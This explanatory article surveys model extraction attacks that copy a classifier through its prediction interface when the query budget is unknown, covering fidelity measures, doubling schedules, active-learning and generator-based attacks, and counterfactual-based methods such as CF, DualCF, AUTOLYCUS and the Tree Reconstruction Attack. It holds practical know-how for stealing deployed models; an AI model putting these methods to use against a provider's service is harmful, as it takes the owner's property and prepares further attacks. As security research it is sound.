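# Anytime model extraction: building a usable copy of a classifier when the query budget is unknown

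## What is model extraction, and when is an attack "anytime"?

Model extraction means copying a machine-learning model by sending it inputs and observing its outputs, without access to its internals. Many companies keep a trained model on their own servers and let customers use it only through an interface, often for a fee per request. The parameters stay secret, but each output reveals a little about the model's behavior, and an attacker who collects enough outputs can build a copy from them. An extraction attack is *anytime* if the attacker has a usable copy no matter when access ends.

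Suppose a lender's classifier takes an applicant's yearly income and existing debt, each between 0 and 100 thousand dollars, and returns "approve" if the income is above 30 and the debt is at most 60, and "refuse" otherwise. An attacker who doesn't know this rule submits an invented applicant with income 50 and debt 20, and the classifier returns "approve". The attacker then submits one with income 20 and the same debt, gets "refuse", and learns that the label changes somewhere between the two incomes. The lender's classifier is the *target model*, each invented applicant is a *query*, and the attacker's copy is the *surrogate*. The *query budget* is the number of queries the attacker can make before access ends. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) considers attackers who know the type of model or the distribution of its training data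 beforehand, as well as attackers who know neither.

### What comes back, and why anyone wants it

At a minimum, an interface returns only a label. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) lists the richer options: the label with a confidence score, the scores of the few most likely classes, the scores of all classes, and the logits, which are the raw numbers from which a network computes its probabilities.

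An attacker needs far fewer queries when the classifier returns probabilities instead of only labels. Logistic regression is the extreme case. It computes a weighted sum of the $d$ features plus a constant and converts the result into a probability. Anyone who sees the probability can reverse that conversion, so each answer gives a linear equation in $d+1$ unknowns, and $d+1$ well-chosen queries recover the full model (three, if the lender's classifier were of this kind). When Tramèr and colleagues worked from labels alone, their attacks on multiclass regressions and neural networks needed up to 100 times as many queries. In *HODA*, Sadeghzadeh, Sobhanian and colleagues (2022) gave several attacks 50,000 queries each against a classifier that sorts images into 100 classes. The strongest surrogate agreed with the target on 64.9% of test images when the attacker saw full probabilities, and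 on 34.6% with only labels.

Some interfaces also return a *counterfactual*, meaning an input close to the queried one that receives a different label. For a refused applicant with income 25 and debt 20, it would be the same applicant with an income just above 30. This helps people who have been turned down, and Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2025), in *From Counterfactuals to Trees*, cite the transparency rules of the EU AI Act as one reason why providers add explanations to their services. But the closest possible counterfactual lies right at the boundary where the label changes, so in this example a single one gives an attacker the income threshold. With labels alone, the attacker would need about ten queries, halving the range each time, to find the threshold to within 0.1 on a scale of 0 to 100.

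Jagielski and colleagues distinguish two motives for extraction, theft and reconnaissance. A thief wants the service without paying for it, or without paying to collect data and train a model. Someone doing reconnaissance uses the copy to prepare other attacks, such as finding inputs that fool a spam filter or working out whether a given person's record was in the training data. Both are easier with access to the parameters.

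Stealing a model may not save money, though much of the literature assumes it does. In *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) put the cost of labelling CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small photographs, at $2,000 to $2,400. An attack that generates all its own images needs around 20 million queries, so it saves money only if each query costs less than $0.00012. The lowest price that Tramèr and colleagues reported for one service in 2016 was $0.50 per 1,000 queries, which would bring the attack to $10,000. An attacker who already holds 3,000 realistic images breaks even at $0.80 a label, but has already done much of the expensive work. This comparison doesn't apply to an attacker whose motive is reconnaissance, because that attacker wants this particular model and not just any good one.

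### Accuracy, fidelity and functional equivalence

A thief and a scout therefore want different copies, and Jagielski and colleagues supply the definitions. Write $f$ for the target and $\hat f$ for the surrogate, each returning a label. *Accuracy* is the chance that the surrogate gives the true label $y$:

$$\Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\hat f(x)=y\big].$$

*Fidelity* is the chance that it gives the target's label, right or wrong:

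$$F_D(\hat f)=\Pr_{x\sim D}\big[\hat f(x)=f(x)\big].$$

If the lender's classifier wrongly refuses a certain group of reliable borrowers, a surrogate with high fidelity refuses them too, while an accurate one approves them. Fidelity still limits how far the surrogate's accuracy can be from the target's. Suppose the target is right on a share $a$ of inputs and the surrogate agrees with it on a share $\varphi$. The surrogate's accuracy then lies between $a-(1-\varphi)$ and $a+(1-\varphi)$, depending on whether they disagree where the target is right or wrong. If the target has 90% accuracy and the surrogate has 95% fidelity, the surrogate's accuracy can be anywhere from 85% to 95%.

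*Functional equivalence* means that $\hat f(x)=f(x)$ for every possible input $x$, so fidelity is 1 on any distribution. This is the strongest goal an attacker can realistically set. Recovering the exact parameters is usually impossible, because different parameters can produce the same behaviour. For example, many networks use ReLU units, which pass on positive values and turn negative ones into zero. Doubling the weights and bias going into such a unit and halving the weights coming out leaves the network's outputs unchanged, so no query could detect the difference.

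Even functional equivalence can be out of reach in practice. Jagielski and colleagues prove that some small networks, of width $3k$, require on the order of $p^k$ queries, where $p$ is the number of values a feature can take. Such a network can behave differently on a fraction of the input space as small as $p^{-k}$, and in the worst case the attacker has to search the whole space to find that region. With 8-bit pixels ($p=256$) and $k=3$, that is about 17 million queries for a network nine units wide. The bound concerns specially built networks, so it tells us little about typical ones, but it rules out a general guarantee that an attack will finish in practice.

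Fidelity depends heavily on the $D$ in its formula. *Uniform fidelity* takes $D$ to be even over the whole input space, while *test fidelity* takes it from real data. In the lender example, suppose there are two unfinished surrogates. One has found only the income threshold and approves everybody with an income above 30. It is wrong when income exceeds 30 and debt exceeds 60, which is a rectangle of 70 by 40, or 28% of the square of possible applicants. The other has found only the debt threshold and approves everybody with a debt of 60 or less. It is wrong when income is at most 30 and debt is at most 60, which is a rectangle of 30 by 60, or 18% of the square. Now suppose that only 2 of 100 real applicants fall in the first rectangle, while 25 fall in the second. The first surrogate is then wrong about fewer real applicants, even though it is wrong on more of the square.

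| Surrogate | Uniform fidelity | Test fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Knows only the income threshold | 72% | 98% |
| Knows only the debt threshold | 82% | 75% |

A copy's fidelity can differ widely between test data and uniformly random inputs. Jagielski and colleagues trained surrogates on the target's own training set of small clothing pictures, which is about the most favourable situation for an attacker, and found a fidelity of 93.4% on test pictures and 60.2% on uniformly random inputs. In one attack by Tramèr and colleagues on a small neural network, the gap nearly closed with more queries. Fidelity was 98.17% on test data and 94.32% on uniform inputs after 1,112 queries, and 99.96% and 99.99% after 11,125.

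The more useful of the two measures depends on the kind of input. A uniformly random image is coloured noise, and Shafran and colleagues estimate that for CIFAR-10 classifiers, a random input has a 0.00001% chance of resembling the real data. Uniform fidelity on such images therefore mostly measures agreement on noise. In a table with a few columns, a random row much more often describes a plausible person. Khouna and colleagues work with tables and measure fidelity mainly on 3,000 uniform points. This is a sensible check on an attack meant to recover the whole function, but a thief with real customers would not care about fidelity on uniform points.

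### Trees, forests and boxes

The lender's rule is a small *decision tree*, which sorts an input through a series of tests that each compare one feature with one threshold. The lender's tree first checks whether the income is above 30. If it isn't, the label is "refuse". If it is, the tree checks whether the debt is at most 60. Each path ends in a leaf, which carries a label. Since each test uses a single feature, each leaf covers a rectangle with sides parallel to the axes, or a box when there are more than two features. This is what "axis-parallel boundaries" means. A *split level* is a threshold on one feature at which the model can change its label. The lender's tree has two split levels, and a larger tree may use the same one in several branches.

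A *random forest* consists of many trees, each fitted to a different random sample of the data, which vote on the label. Suppose the lender used three trees, where one approves incomes above 30, one approves debts up to 60, and one approves incomes above 50. With a majority vote, applicants with debts up to 60 need an income above 30, and those with larger debts need an income above 50. The boundary is a staircase, but each step still runs parallel to an axis, at a threshold taken from one of the trees. This holds in general, which lets Khouna and colleagues treat a whole forest as one decision tree, usually a big one.

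How big is a matter of counting. If feature $i$ has $s_i$ split levels, they cut that feature into $s_i+1$ intervals, and all $m$ features together cut the input space into

$$\prod_{i=1}^{m}(s_i+1)$$

cells. The three-tree forest has two income levels and one debt level, hence six cells. Ten features with three levels each give $4^{10}$, or just over a million. Neighbouring cells often share a label, and a real model tends to be much simpler than its grid, but the attacker doesn't know in advance how much simpler.

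### Anytime algorithms

The word "anytime" comes from robot planning. Dean and Boddy (1988), in *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning*, describe a robot that must classify each object on a conveyor belt before it reaches the end. The objects arrive at irregular intervals, so the time available for each one varies widely. Dean and Boddy wanted procedures that can be suspended and resumed with almost no overhead, that return some answer whenever they are stopped, and whose answers improve with time in a well-behaved way. They coined the name *anytime algorithms* for the last two properties, which distinguish these procedures from others. Zilberstein's (1996) survey of the resulting field, *Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems*, describes the benefit as a trade of deliberation time against quality, for problems where the best answer is infeasible to compute or not worth computing.

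Later work divides these algorithms by whether their running time must be set in advance. An *interruptible algorithm* returns a result whenever it is stopped. *Scheduling Contract Algorithms on Multiple Processors* (Bernstein, Perkins and colleagues, 2002) defines a *contract algorithm* as one that also does better with more time, but must be given the total before it starts. If it is given an hour but stopped after fifty minutes, it may have no result to return. Running it repeatedly with longer and longer time limits makes it interruptible, but takes extra time.

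Model extraction is limited by how many answers the attacker can get from the target, not by computing time. An attacker can compute for a week between queries, as long as the account still works. Otherwise, the ideas behind anytime algorithms carry over. Khouna and colleagues require an attack to leave a usable classifier even if it is interrupted, because the attacker often doesn't know the query budget and different targets need different numbers of queries. Their Tree Reconstruction Attack (TRA) does this by giving every region of the input space a provisional label as soon as it creates the region.

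An attacker may not know the query budget because the provider may limit requests per day and tighten the limit without notice. If the provider charges per query, the budget also depends on the attacker's money and on a price the provider sets. A provider that becomes suspicious may close the account, and the attacker finds out only when the answers stop. The owner may also retrain the target and put the new version behind the same interface, so that old and new answers come from two different models. Even an attacker guaranteed 10,000 queries has much the same problem, because nobody outside the company can say beforehand whether copying this target takes 2,000 queries or 200,000.

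Dean and Boddy described an anytime algorithm by its *performance profile*, the quality of its answer as a function of the time spent. Some of their profiles jump once, from nothing to the full value. Others climb in a straight line, with or without a ceiling, and others show diminishing returns, so that the curve never gets steeper as time goes on. The counterpart here is the *fidelity curve*. If $\hat f_q$ is the surrogate after $q$ queries, the curve is

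$$F_D(q)=\Pr_{x\sim D}\big[\hat f_q(x)=f(x)\big],$$

and like fidelity itself it depends on $D$. Nor does it start at zero. A surrogate that refuses everyone already matches the lender's classifier on 58% of the square. The two unfinished surrogates in the table above are early points on two such curves. If the interface returns the nearest counterfactual, a query at income 50 and debt 50 reveals the debt threshold, which is 10 away, and a query at income 40 and debt 20 reveals the income threshold. An attacker who makes both queries ends up with the lender's rule in either order. One who loses access after the first has a surrogate with a test fidelity of 75% or of 98%, depending on which query came first.

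Larger attacks can differ in the same way. Here are two invented ones that both reach a perfect copy at 1,000 queries:

| Queries made | 100 | 250 | 500 | 750 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity of attack A | 80% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 100% |
| Fidelity of attack B | 55% | 60% | 70% | 85% | 100% |

A report that gives only the final score, or only the number of queries to a perfect copy, would rate them equal. For an attacker who is certain of 1,000 queries they are equal. But if access ends after a random number of queries $T$, what counts is the expected fidelity at the cut-off,

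$$\sum_q \Pr[T=q]\;F_D(q),$$

and if the five columns are equally likely this comes to 92.6% for A and 74% for B. The owner's side of it is no less lopsided: cutting off access at 500 queries leaves attacker B with a poor copy and attacker A with a fairly good one.

Comparing attacks only after many queries can hide large differences earlier on. Jagielski and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 classifier both by plain training on the target's answers and with MixMatch, a method that also learns from images the attacker never sends to the target. With 4,000 queries, the test fidelities were 87.4% and 94.0%, a difference of under 7 points. With 250 queries, they were 53.6% and 88.8%, a difference of 35 points. MixMatch's lead comes from the extra unlabelled images rather than a better order of queries. Each result comes from training runs with the number of labels fixed beforehand, as in a contract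 algorithm whose budget the attacker guessed correctly, so the results only approximate those of an interrupted attack.

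## Can an attack that trains a surrogate be interrupted without loss?

Most extraction attacks collect answers first and fit a model to them afterwards. *Model Extraction Attacks Revisited* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2023) divides this process into three steps: the attacker chooses some inputs, sends them to the target, and trains a surrogate on the inputs and the target's answers. In the simplest version, the attacker draws a fixed number of inputs at random from unlabelled data and trains once, at the end. In more elaborate versions, the attacker repeats the steps, using the current surrogate to help choose the next inputs.

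An attacker who planned for 10,000 queries and lost access after 6,000 could still train a surrogate on the answers already collected. The attack resembles a contract algorithm in that the attacker chooses the number of queries beforehand and has no surrogate until the training.

### The doubling argument

Any contract algorithm can be made interruptible if it is given a constant factor more time. *Composing Real-Time Systems* (Russell and Zilberstein, 1991) does this by running the algorithm repeatedly, doubling the time limit for each run, and returning the result of the longest run that has finished.

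Take runs of length 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. The worst moment for an interruption is just before a run ends, because all the time spent on that run goes to waste. If the run of length $2^i$ is about to end, the time elapsed is $1+2+\dots+2^i=2^{i+1}-1$, and the longest finished run has length $2^{i-1}$. The ratio of the two is

$$\frac{2^{i+1}-1}{2^{i-1}}=4-\frac{1}{2^{i-1}}<4.$$

So whenever the interruption comes, the attacker has a result from a run that took at least a quarter of the total time spent. *Contract Scheduling With Predictions* (Angelopoulos and Kamali, 2020) calls the worst-case ratio of total time to the length of the longest finished run the *acceleration ratio*, because a processor that many times faster would make up for not knowing the deadline.

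Doubling is also the best growth rate. If each run is $a$ times as long as the one before, the same calculation gives a ratio that approaches

$$\frac{a^{i+1}/(a-1)}{a^{i-1}}=\frac{a^2}{a-1},$$

which is smallest at $a=2$. Growth by a factor of 1.5 wastes more time on short runs, growth by a factor of 3 means a longer wait for the next result, and both give 4.5. Schedules that don't grow by a constant factor do no better, and according to *Decision-Theoretic Approaches for Improved Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025), doubling schedules are the only optimal ones under very mild assumptions. The guarantee does assume that the first run finishes. If an interruption can come before that, no schedule has a finite ratio.

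Predicting the deadline helps only if the prediction is very accurate. Angelopoulos and Kamali scale the doubling schedule so that one run ends exactly at the predicted time. If the prediction is right, the ratio at that time is 2 instead of 4, and the worst case is still 4. If the interruption comes slightly earlier, that run is unfinished and the ratio is back at about 4.

If the method were applied literally to extraction, an attacker would make 100 queries and train a surrogate, then start again with 200 fresh queries, then 400, then 800. If access ends after 1,499 queries, the last run is one answer short, and the attacker has to use the surrogate trained on 400 queries. The attacker has then made about 3.75 times as many queries as that surrogate was trained on.

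### Why stored answers change the calculation

No attacker would discard the 799 answers from the unfinished run or the 300 from the first two runs. The doubling argument concerns algorithms that lose computing time when interrupted. When a provider closes an account, the attacker loses access to the target but keeps every answer and can train for as long as necessary. An attacker who has made 1,499 queries can therefore fit a surrogate to all 1,499 answers. The stored answers become unreliable only if the target changes.

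Fitting a surrogate after the interruption is always possible, then, but its quality depends on which queries came first. Let $\hat f_{q\mid N}$ be the surrogate fitted to the first $q$ answers of an attack that was planned for $N$ queries. The loss from an interruption after $q$ queries is

$$L(q,N)=F_D(\hat f_{q\mid q})-F_D(\hat f_{q\mid N}),$$

the difference between an attacker who knew the budget and one who expected more. For random choice this is zero on average, whatever $q$ and $N$ are, because the first 6,000 of 10,000 random draws are themselves 6,000 random draws. The plainest attack in the literature is thus perfectly interruptible as far as queries go.

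Experiments by Liang and colleagues show roughly how fidelity rises with the number of queries. They queried commercial services that classify facial expressions, using public photo collections, and kept a fifth of each collection for testing. Against one service, choosing queries at random gave a test fidelity of 68.9% after 256 queries, 77.4% after 1,024, 81.4% after 4,096 and 84.4% after the whole pool of about 12,200. An attacker cut off after 4,096 queries, a third of the way through, would therefore have lost only 3 points of fidelity.

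How the attacker trains the surrogate can matter far more, and changing the training takes no further queries. Liang and colleagues also attacked services that judge the sentiment of film reviews. With one service's answers, a text network reached a fidelity of 36.4% when trained from scratch and 84.5% when it had first been trained on ordinary text. Changing only the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights during training, raised another surrogate's fidelity from 42.9% to 81.2%.

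Some of the information in an answer only becomes useful with the right processing. Neural networks tend to be overconfident, so the probabilities they return often put nearly all the weight on one class, and a surrogate learns little from the tiny differences among the others. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient and Effective Model Extraction*, show that an attacker can flatten stored probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_c$ without access to the network's raw outputs, by computing

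$$p_j^{(\tau)}=\frac{p_j^{1/\tau}}{\sum_{l=1}^{c}p_l^{1/\tau}}$$

for a large number $\tau$. This gives the same result as dividing the raw outputs by $\tau$ before converting them into probabilities. Together with training on smaller images first, it raised a surrogate's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 91.6%, for an older attack, to 95.5%, with 50,000 queries in both cases. The target itself had an accuracy of 95.0%, so the better surrogate was slightly more accurate than the model it copied. Zhu and colleagues don't report fidelity.

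MixMatch also suits an attack that may be interrupted, because the attacker can add its unlabelled images after access has ended. Against real services it gained much less than the 35 points that Jagielski and colleagues found in the laboratory. With 256 queries, Liang and colleagues measured a gain of 1.3 points against one service and 8.3 points against another, on a different set of photos.

An attacker needs to compare all these training methods without querying the target again, and can do so by holding back some of the stored answers as a test set. This leaves slightly less data for training.

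### Choosing queries with the surrogate's help

An attacker who chooses queries at random loses nothing if interrupted, but random choice may be inefficient at any budget. In *active learning*, the learner picks the inputs that seem most worth labelling. In extraction, the attacker usually trains a first surrogate on a few random queries and uses it to pick the next ones.

An *uncertainty rule* picks the inputs for which the current surrogate's predictions are least certain, normally those near its boundary. If the attacker already knows roughly where the boundary is, this refines it quickly. But the surrogate may be wrong with high confidence elsewhere. Suppose the lender's classifier from the first section also refused everyone with an income above 95, perhaps because another department handles them. A surrogate that has learnt "higher incomes get approved" would be most confident in that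 region, so the attacker would send no queries there. The mistake covers 3% of the square of possible applicants, and further queries near the old boundary would not correct it.

Liang and colleagues tested a closely related rule, in which the attacker alters real photos until they lie near the surrogate's boundary before sending them. With 512 queries to the same service, fidelity was about 3 points lower than with random choice on one set of photos and about 5 or 6 points higher on another. An attacker probably couldn't tell beforehand which result to expect.

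A *diversity rule* spreads the queries out. ActiveThief, an attack that Liang and colleagues reimplemented, uses a version called k-center greedy. In its usual form, the attacker always picks the input that is farthest from everything picked so far. This order suits an unknown budget well, because for every $k$ the first $k$ picks cover the pool almost as well as any $k$ points could. The proof is short:

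1. Let $r$ be the distance from the first $k$ picks to the input farthest from them, which would be the next pick. Every input in the pool is then within $r$ of some pick.
2. These $k+1$ inputs are all at least $r$ apart, since each was at least that far from its predecessors when the attacker picked it.
3. Now take any $k$ points as centres. Two of the $k+1$ inputs must share the same nearest centre, and at least one of the two is $r/2$ or more away from it.

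No other set of $k$ points can reduce the greatest distance to less than half of what the greedy order achieves, but this holds only if the distances stay the same. ActiveThief measures distance in the surrogate's internal representation of the inputs, which changes each time the attacker retrains. Early on, the representation is poor, so two faces that are far apart in it may differ only in lighting. Good coverage also does not guarantee high fidelity.

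Liang and colleagues measured the following test fidelities for random choice and for their version of ActiveThief. RAFDB and EXPW are collections of face photos.

| Service and photos | Choice of queries | 1,024 queries | 2,048 | 4,096 | 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First service, RAFDB | Random | 76.7% | 79.3% | 81.8% | 83.2% |
| First service, RAFDB | ActiveThief | 76.5% | 79.2% | 82.0% | 84.0% |
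| First service, EXPW | Random | 75.9% | 78.5% | 79.8% | 81.6% |
| First service, EXPW | ActiveThief | 74.6% | 77.1% | 79.4% | 81.0% |
| Second service, RAFDB | Random | 53.5% | 57.1% | 59.4% | 61.7% |
| Second service, RAFDB | ActiveThief | 52.1% | 56.0% | 58.8% | 61.8% |

ActiveThief was behind in all three comparisons at 1,024 and 2,048 queries, and its largest lead, at 8,192, was 0.8 points. Liang and colleagues suspect that the surrogate becomes good enough to guide the choice of queries only after most of them have been used. ActiveThief is therefore a poor fit for an attacker who may be cut off, since it does worse early and any benefit comes late.

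Several of the individual differences are no larger than the variation between repeated runs, so I would not read too much into them. With RAFDB, 8,192 queries also use up two thirds of the pool, so any two methods must choose many of the same photos. But the original ActiveThief results, as reported by Liang and colleagues, point the same way. On CIFAR-10, k-center greedy gained just under 1 point on average but was 0.62 points behind at 25,000 queries.

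### Batches and quotas that depend on the budget

Retraining after every answer would be slow, so attackers who use active learning send queries in batches, and they choose the batch size based on the budget they expect. An attacker who expects 10,000 queries might plan ten batches of 1,000. If access ends after 2,500, the surrogate has been retrained only twice, and the first 1,000 queries were random. An attacker who had known the limit was 2,500 could have used batches of 250 and retrained nine times along the way.

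Smaller batches reduce this loss and require only more computing time. If training takes a lot of computing, the attacker can apply the doubling argument to the training rather than to the queries, and retrain each time the number of answers has doubled. The attacker then always chooses queries using a surrogate trained on at least half of the answers collected so far. Starting from 100 answers, seven trainings are enough for 12,800 queries.

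AUTOLYCUS, an attack by Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2023), in *AUTOLYCUS*, depends on the budget in a different way. It targets services that return an explanation with each label, in one of two common forms. LIME fits a simple model around the queried input and reports, for the most important features, the range of values behind the label. SHAP only scores how much each feature contributed. The attack then works as follows:

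1. The attacker starts a queue with a few known inputs from each class.
2. The attacker sends the first input in the queue and gets a label and an explanation.
3. If that label has not reached its quota, the attacker stores the pair and creates new inputs by changing the most important features. With LIME, a change takes the feature just past the edge of the reported range. If a refused applicant's explanation named incomes up to 30, for example, the new applicant would have an income of 30.01.
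4. The new inputs go to the back of the queue, and the attacker returns to step 2.
5. The attacker stops when the queue is empty, the budget is used up, or the classes have enough examples, and then trains the surrogate.

The quota prevents a common label from crowding out a rare one. If the attacker doesn't know how common each class is, Oksuz and colleagues recommend setting the quota near $Q/t$, where $Q$ is the query budget and $t$ is the number of classes. With two classes and an expected budget of 1,000 queries, the quota is about 500 examples per class.

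A quota of 500 has no effect if access ends after 200 queries. The attacker may have 180 refusals and 20 approvals, whereas a quota of 100 would have stopped the search around refused applicants halfway through and left more queries for variants of approved ones. If access lasts for 5,000 queries, a quota of 500 is too low, because the algorithm discards any further answers with a label that has reached the quota, even though each answer used a query. Keeping all answers and giving rare labels more weight in training would avoid that waste, but it wouldn't recover the queries already used in the wrong region.

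Choosing $k$, the number of features to change, requires a similar guess. A large $k$ produces many variants of each input and can use up the budget before the search gets far from its starting points, while a small $k$ lets the search go further but ignores features that may matter. Against a logistic regression trained on US census records, AUTOLYCUS never exceeded 77% fidelity with $k=1$, but reached 95% after 1,000 queries with $k=5$.

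AUTOLYCUS produces a usable surrogate early. For a decision tree trained on the same census data, its surrogate had a test fidelity of 93.7% after 1,000 queries. Oksuz and colleagues compare this with 18,323 queries for an attack by Tramèr and colleagues that recovers the tree exactly, and 244,188 for an active-learning attack called IWAL. The comparison is a little unfair, since both of those attacks reached 100%, and the first also relies on the service to identify the leaf each input reaches. On Iris, a dataset of 150 flowers, AUTOLYCUS matched a tree perfectly after 10 queries, but the test set contained only about 22 flowers.

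### Generators that have to learn first

All the attacks described so far start with realistic inputs or at least a few known examples. *Data-free* attacks have neither, so they train a second network, the generator, to produce inputs for the target. The generator improves along with the surrogate.

DFME, one of the best-known attacks of this kind, trains the generator to produce images on which the surrogate and target disagree. To improve an image, the attacker needs to know how the target's answer would change if the image changed slightly. The target's internals are hidden, so the attacker estimates this by sending slightly altered copies, which uses many of the queries. A later attack, IDEAL, trains the generator using only the surrogate's predictions and needs far fewer queries.

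Zhu and colleagues compared several attacks on a CIFAR-10 classifier that had an accuracy of 95.0%. None of them used images from CIFAR-10.

| Attack | Source of the inputs | Queries | Surrogate's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFME | Generator | 20,000,000 | 40.6% |
| IDEAL | Generator | 250,000 | 65.2% |
| SPSG | Other photos, altered to confuse the target | 5,000,000 | 88.1% |
| CloudLeak | Other photos, altered to confuse the target | 500,000 | 87.7% |
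| Marich | Other photos, picked by active learning | 100,000 | 90.7% |
| E³ | Other photos, picked by class name | 100,000 | 94.4% |

The accuracies put limits on fidelity. If a surrogate is right on 40.6% of test images and the target is right on 95.0%, they can agree on at most 45.6%. For E³, Zhu and colleagues' own attack, both models must be right on at least 89.3% of the images, so fidelity is at least that high. All the figures come from Zhu and colleagues' experiments, and researchers promoting a new method don't always tune the old ones well. Still, an accuracy gap of more than 50 points, when E³ used a 200th of the queries, would be hard to explain by poor tuning alone.

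Interruption does the most harm to attacks that use a generator to make their queries. An untrained generator produces noise, so the first answers mostly show how the target labels noise. An attacker who planned for 20 million queries and lost access after 200,000 would still have 200,000 stored answers, but few of them would help the surrogate learn how the target labels real photos, and training it on them for longer can't fix that.

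E³ avoids the problem by choosing its inputs before the first query. It uses a language model to compare the target's class names with those of ImageNet, a large public photo collection. It then draws more photos from the ImageNet classes with similar names, so a target that recognises trucks is sent more photos of vehicles. The budget changes how many photos the attacker draws, but not the proportion from each class. If the attacker sends the photos in random order, those sent before an interruption form a smaller set of the same kind, so $L(q,N)$ is zero on average, as with plain random choice.

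### Training on counterfactuals

*Model extraction from counterfactual explanations* (Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs, 2020) introduced CF, the earliest attack to use counterfactuals. For each input the attacker sends, they get its label and a counterfactual with the opposite label, then add the input and the counterfactual to the training data as ordinary examples. Each query therefore gives two labelled points, and with two classes the training data is balanced automatically. After the last query, the attacker trains a neural network on all the collected points.

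No query in CF depends on an earlier answer, so the attacker could send all the queries at once, as Aïvodji and colleagues point out. If they are sent in random order, CF is therefore as interruptible as random choice without counterfactuals. For the same reason, results from separate runs with different budgets show, at least on average, how fidelity changes with the number of queries in a single run. The following figures, each an average over ten runs, are for a small network that predicts from US census records whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year.

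| Attacker's knowledge of the data | 100 queries | 250 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has real records | 89.0% | 92.1% | 93.2% | 94.2% |
| Knows how each feature is distributed | 86.2% | 89.1% | 91.7% | 93.0% |
| Knows only the possible values | 82.3% | 83.3% | 84.5% | 85.1% |

Knowing the data helped more than a larger budget. The attacker with real records did better after 100 queries than the one with only the possible values did after 1,000. Aïvodji and colleagues also trained a surrogate on 8,059 real records with labels but no counterfactuals, and its fidelity was only 81.3%. That baseline is suspiciously weak, because its accuracy was 76.1% and about 76% of the people in this dataset earn $50,000 or less. A surrogate that predicted "no" for everybody would have been about as accurate. The bottom row of the table starts barely above the same level. CF clearly works when the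 attacker has realistic inputs, but this comparison probably exaggerates its advantage over labels alone.

CF also has a flaw called *decision boundary shift* (Wang, Qian and Miao, 2022, *DualCF*), which is worst at the start of the attack. A counterfactual lies right next to the target's boundary, while the query it came from may be far away. A classifier trained on the two as ordinary examples tends to put its boundary about halfway between them.

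In the lender example, the nearest counterfactual for a refused applicant with an income of 10 and a debt of 20 has an income just above 30. A surrogate that draws its boundary midway between the two points puts the income threshold at 20 and wrongly approves everyone with a low debt and an income between 20 and 30. If the applicant's income were 0, the threshold would be 15. In general, a query at distance $d$ from the true boundary shifts the surrogate's boundary by $d/2$.

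More queries help, but only if one of them happens to land closer to the boundary. With $n$ low-debt queries at random incomes between 0 and 30, the closest is on average $30/(n+1)$ away, so the expected shift is

$$\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{30}{n+1}=\frac{15}{n+1}.$$

The error is 7.5 with one query and 1.5 with nine. The attacker already knew the threshold after the first counterfactual, so the error comes entirely from treating that counterfactual like any other training point.

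DualCF, the attack that Wang and colleagues propose, removes most of the shift with a second request:

1. The attacker sends an input and receives its counterfactual.
2. The attacker sends this counterfactual as a new query and receives a counterfactual of the counterfactual, which lies just on the other side of the boundary.
3. The attacker trains the surrogate on the two counterfactuals and leaves out the original input.

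For the applicant with an income of 10, the first counterfactual might have an income of 30.01 and the second an income of 30. Their midpoint is almost exactly the lender's threshold, so DualCF is less sensitive to how far from the threshold the attacker's original query was. Wang and colleagues report that it reaches high fidelity with fewer queries than CF on both synthetic and real data.

DualCF uses a pair of queries for each place it visits on the boundary. With 100 queries, it visits only 50 places, while CF visits up to 100 but locates them less precisely. Fifty precise places are plenty if the boundary is nearly straight, but the attacker may prefer more places if it has many corners. An interruption does little harm to DualCF because the pairs don't depend on each other. At worst, access ends between the two queries, and the attacker leaves out one incomplete pair.

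DualCF needs counterfactuals in both directions, but a lender may explain only its refusals, since approved applicants have no reason to ask how they could be refused. *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) raises this objection and proposes Counterfactual Clamping, which needs explanations only for refused applicants. Without such a correction, an attacker who receives explanations only for refusals can't complete any DualCF pairs and has to use CF, which shifts the surrogate's boundary.

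## How does an attack that divides up the input space have a classifier ready at every step?

The Tree Reconstruction Attack (TRA) of Khouna and colleagues divides the input space into boxes and keeps a label on each one. Whenever an answer reveals a boundary inside a box, TRA replaces that box with smaller ones. The labelled boxes are the surrogate, so the attacker doesn't have to train one and has nothing left to compute when access ends. TRA works on any target with axis-parallel boundaries, including single decision trees, random forests and boosted ensembles, in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones.

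TRA needs a *counterfactual oracle*, a service that takes an input and a region and returns a nearby input that is inside the region and has a different label. If the region contains no such input, the oracle has to report this. The ordinary counterfactuals that CF and DualCF use are not enough for TRA.

### Cutting and closing regions

A region is a box, such as "incomes from 30 to 50 and debts up to 60". The attacker keeps a queue of regions to examine, and at the start the queue contains only the whole input space. The attack then works as follows:

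1. The attacker takes the next region from the queue and finds its centre.
2. The attacker sends the centre and the region to the service, and receives the centre's label and, if one exists, a counterfactual inside the region.
3. If there is a counterfactual, the attacker checks which features differ between it and the centre, and cuts the region at the counterfactual's value for each of them. The piece with the centre takes the centre's label, and the piece with the counterfactual takes the counterfactual's label. Both labels are provisional, and all the pieces join the queue.
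4. If there is no counterfactual, the whole region must have the centre's label. The attacker makes that label final and closes the region.
5. The attacker returns to step 1 until the queue is empty.

The centre's label may differ from the provisional label that the region had before, in which case the new label replaces the old one.

*Cutpurse* (2026), a paper on extraction attacks that use explanations, describes TRA as an axis-aligned binary search. This is slightly misleading, because a binary search always cuts in the middle, while TRA cuts at the counterfactual.

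Most counterfactuals in small examples differ from the centre in one feature, but the nearest one may lie past a corner and differ in two. Cutting on both features can leave a piece that contains neither the centre nor the counterfactual. Such a piece can have either label until the attack reaches it.

### An example with two thresholds

This example is invented, but its two thresholds come from an illustration by Khouna and colleagues. The features $x_1$ and $x_2$ both range from 0 to 1. The target returns A if $x_2$ is above 0.4 and $x_1$ is at most 0.7, and B otherwise.

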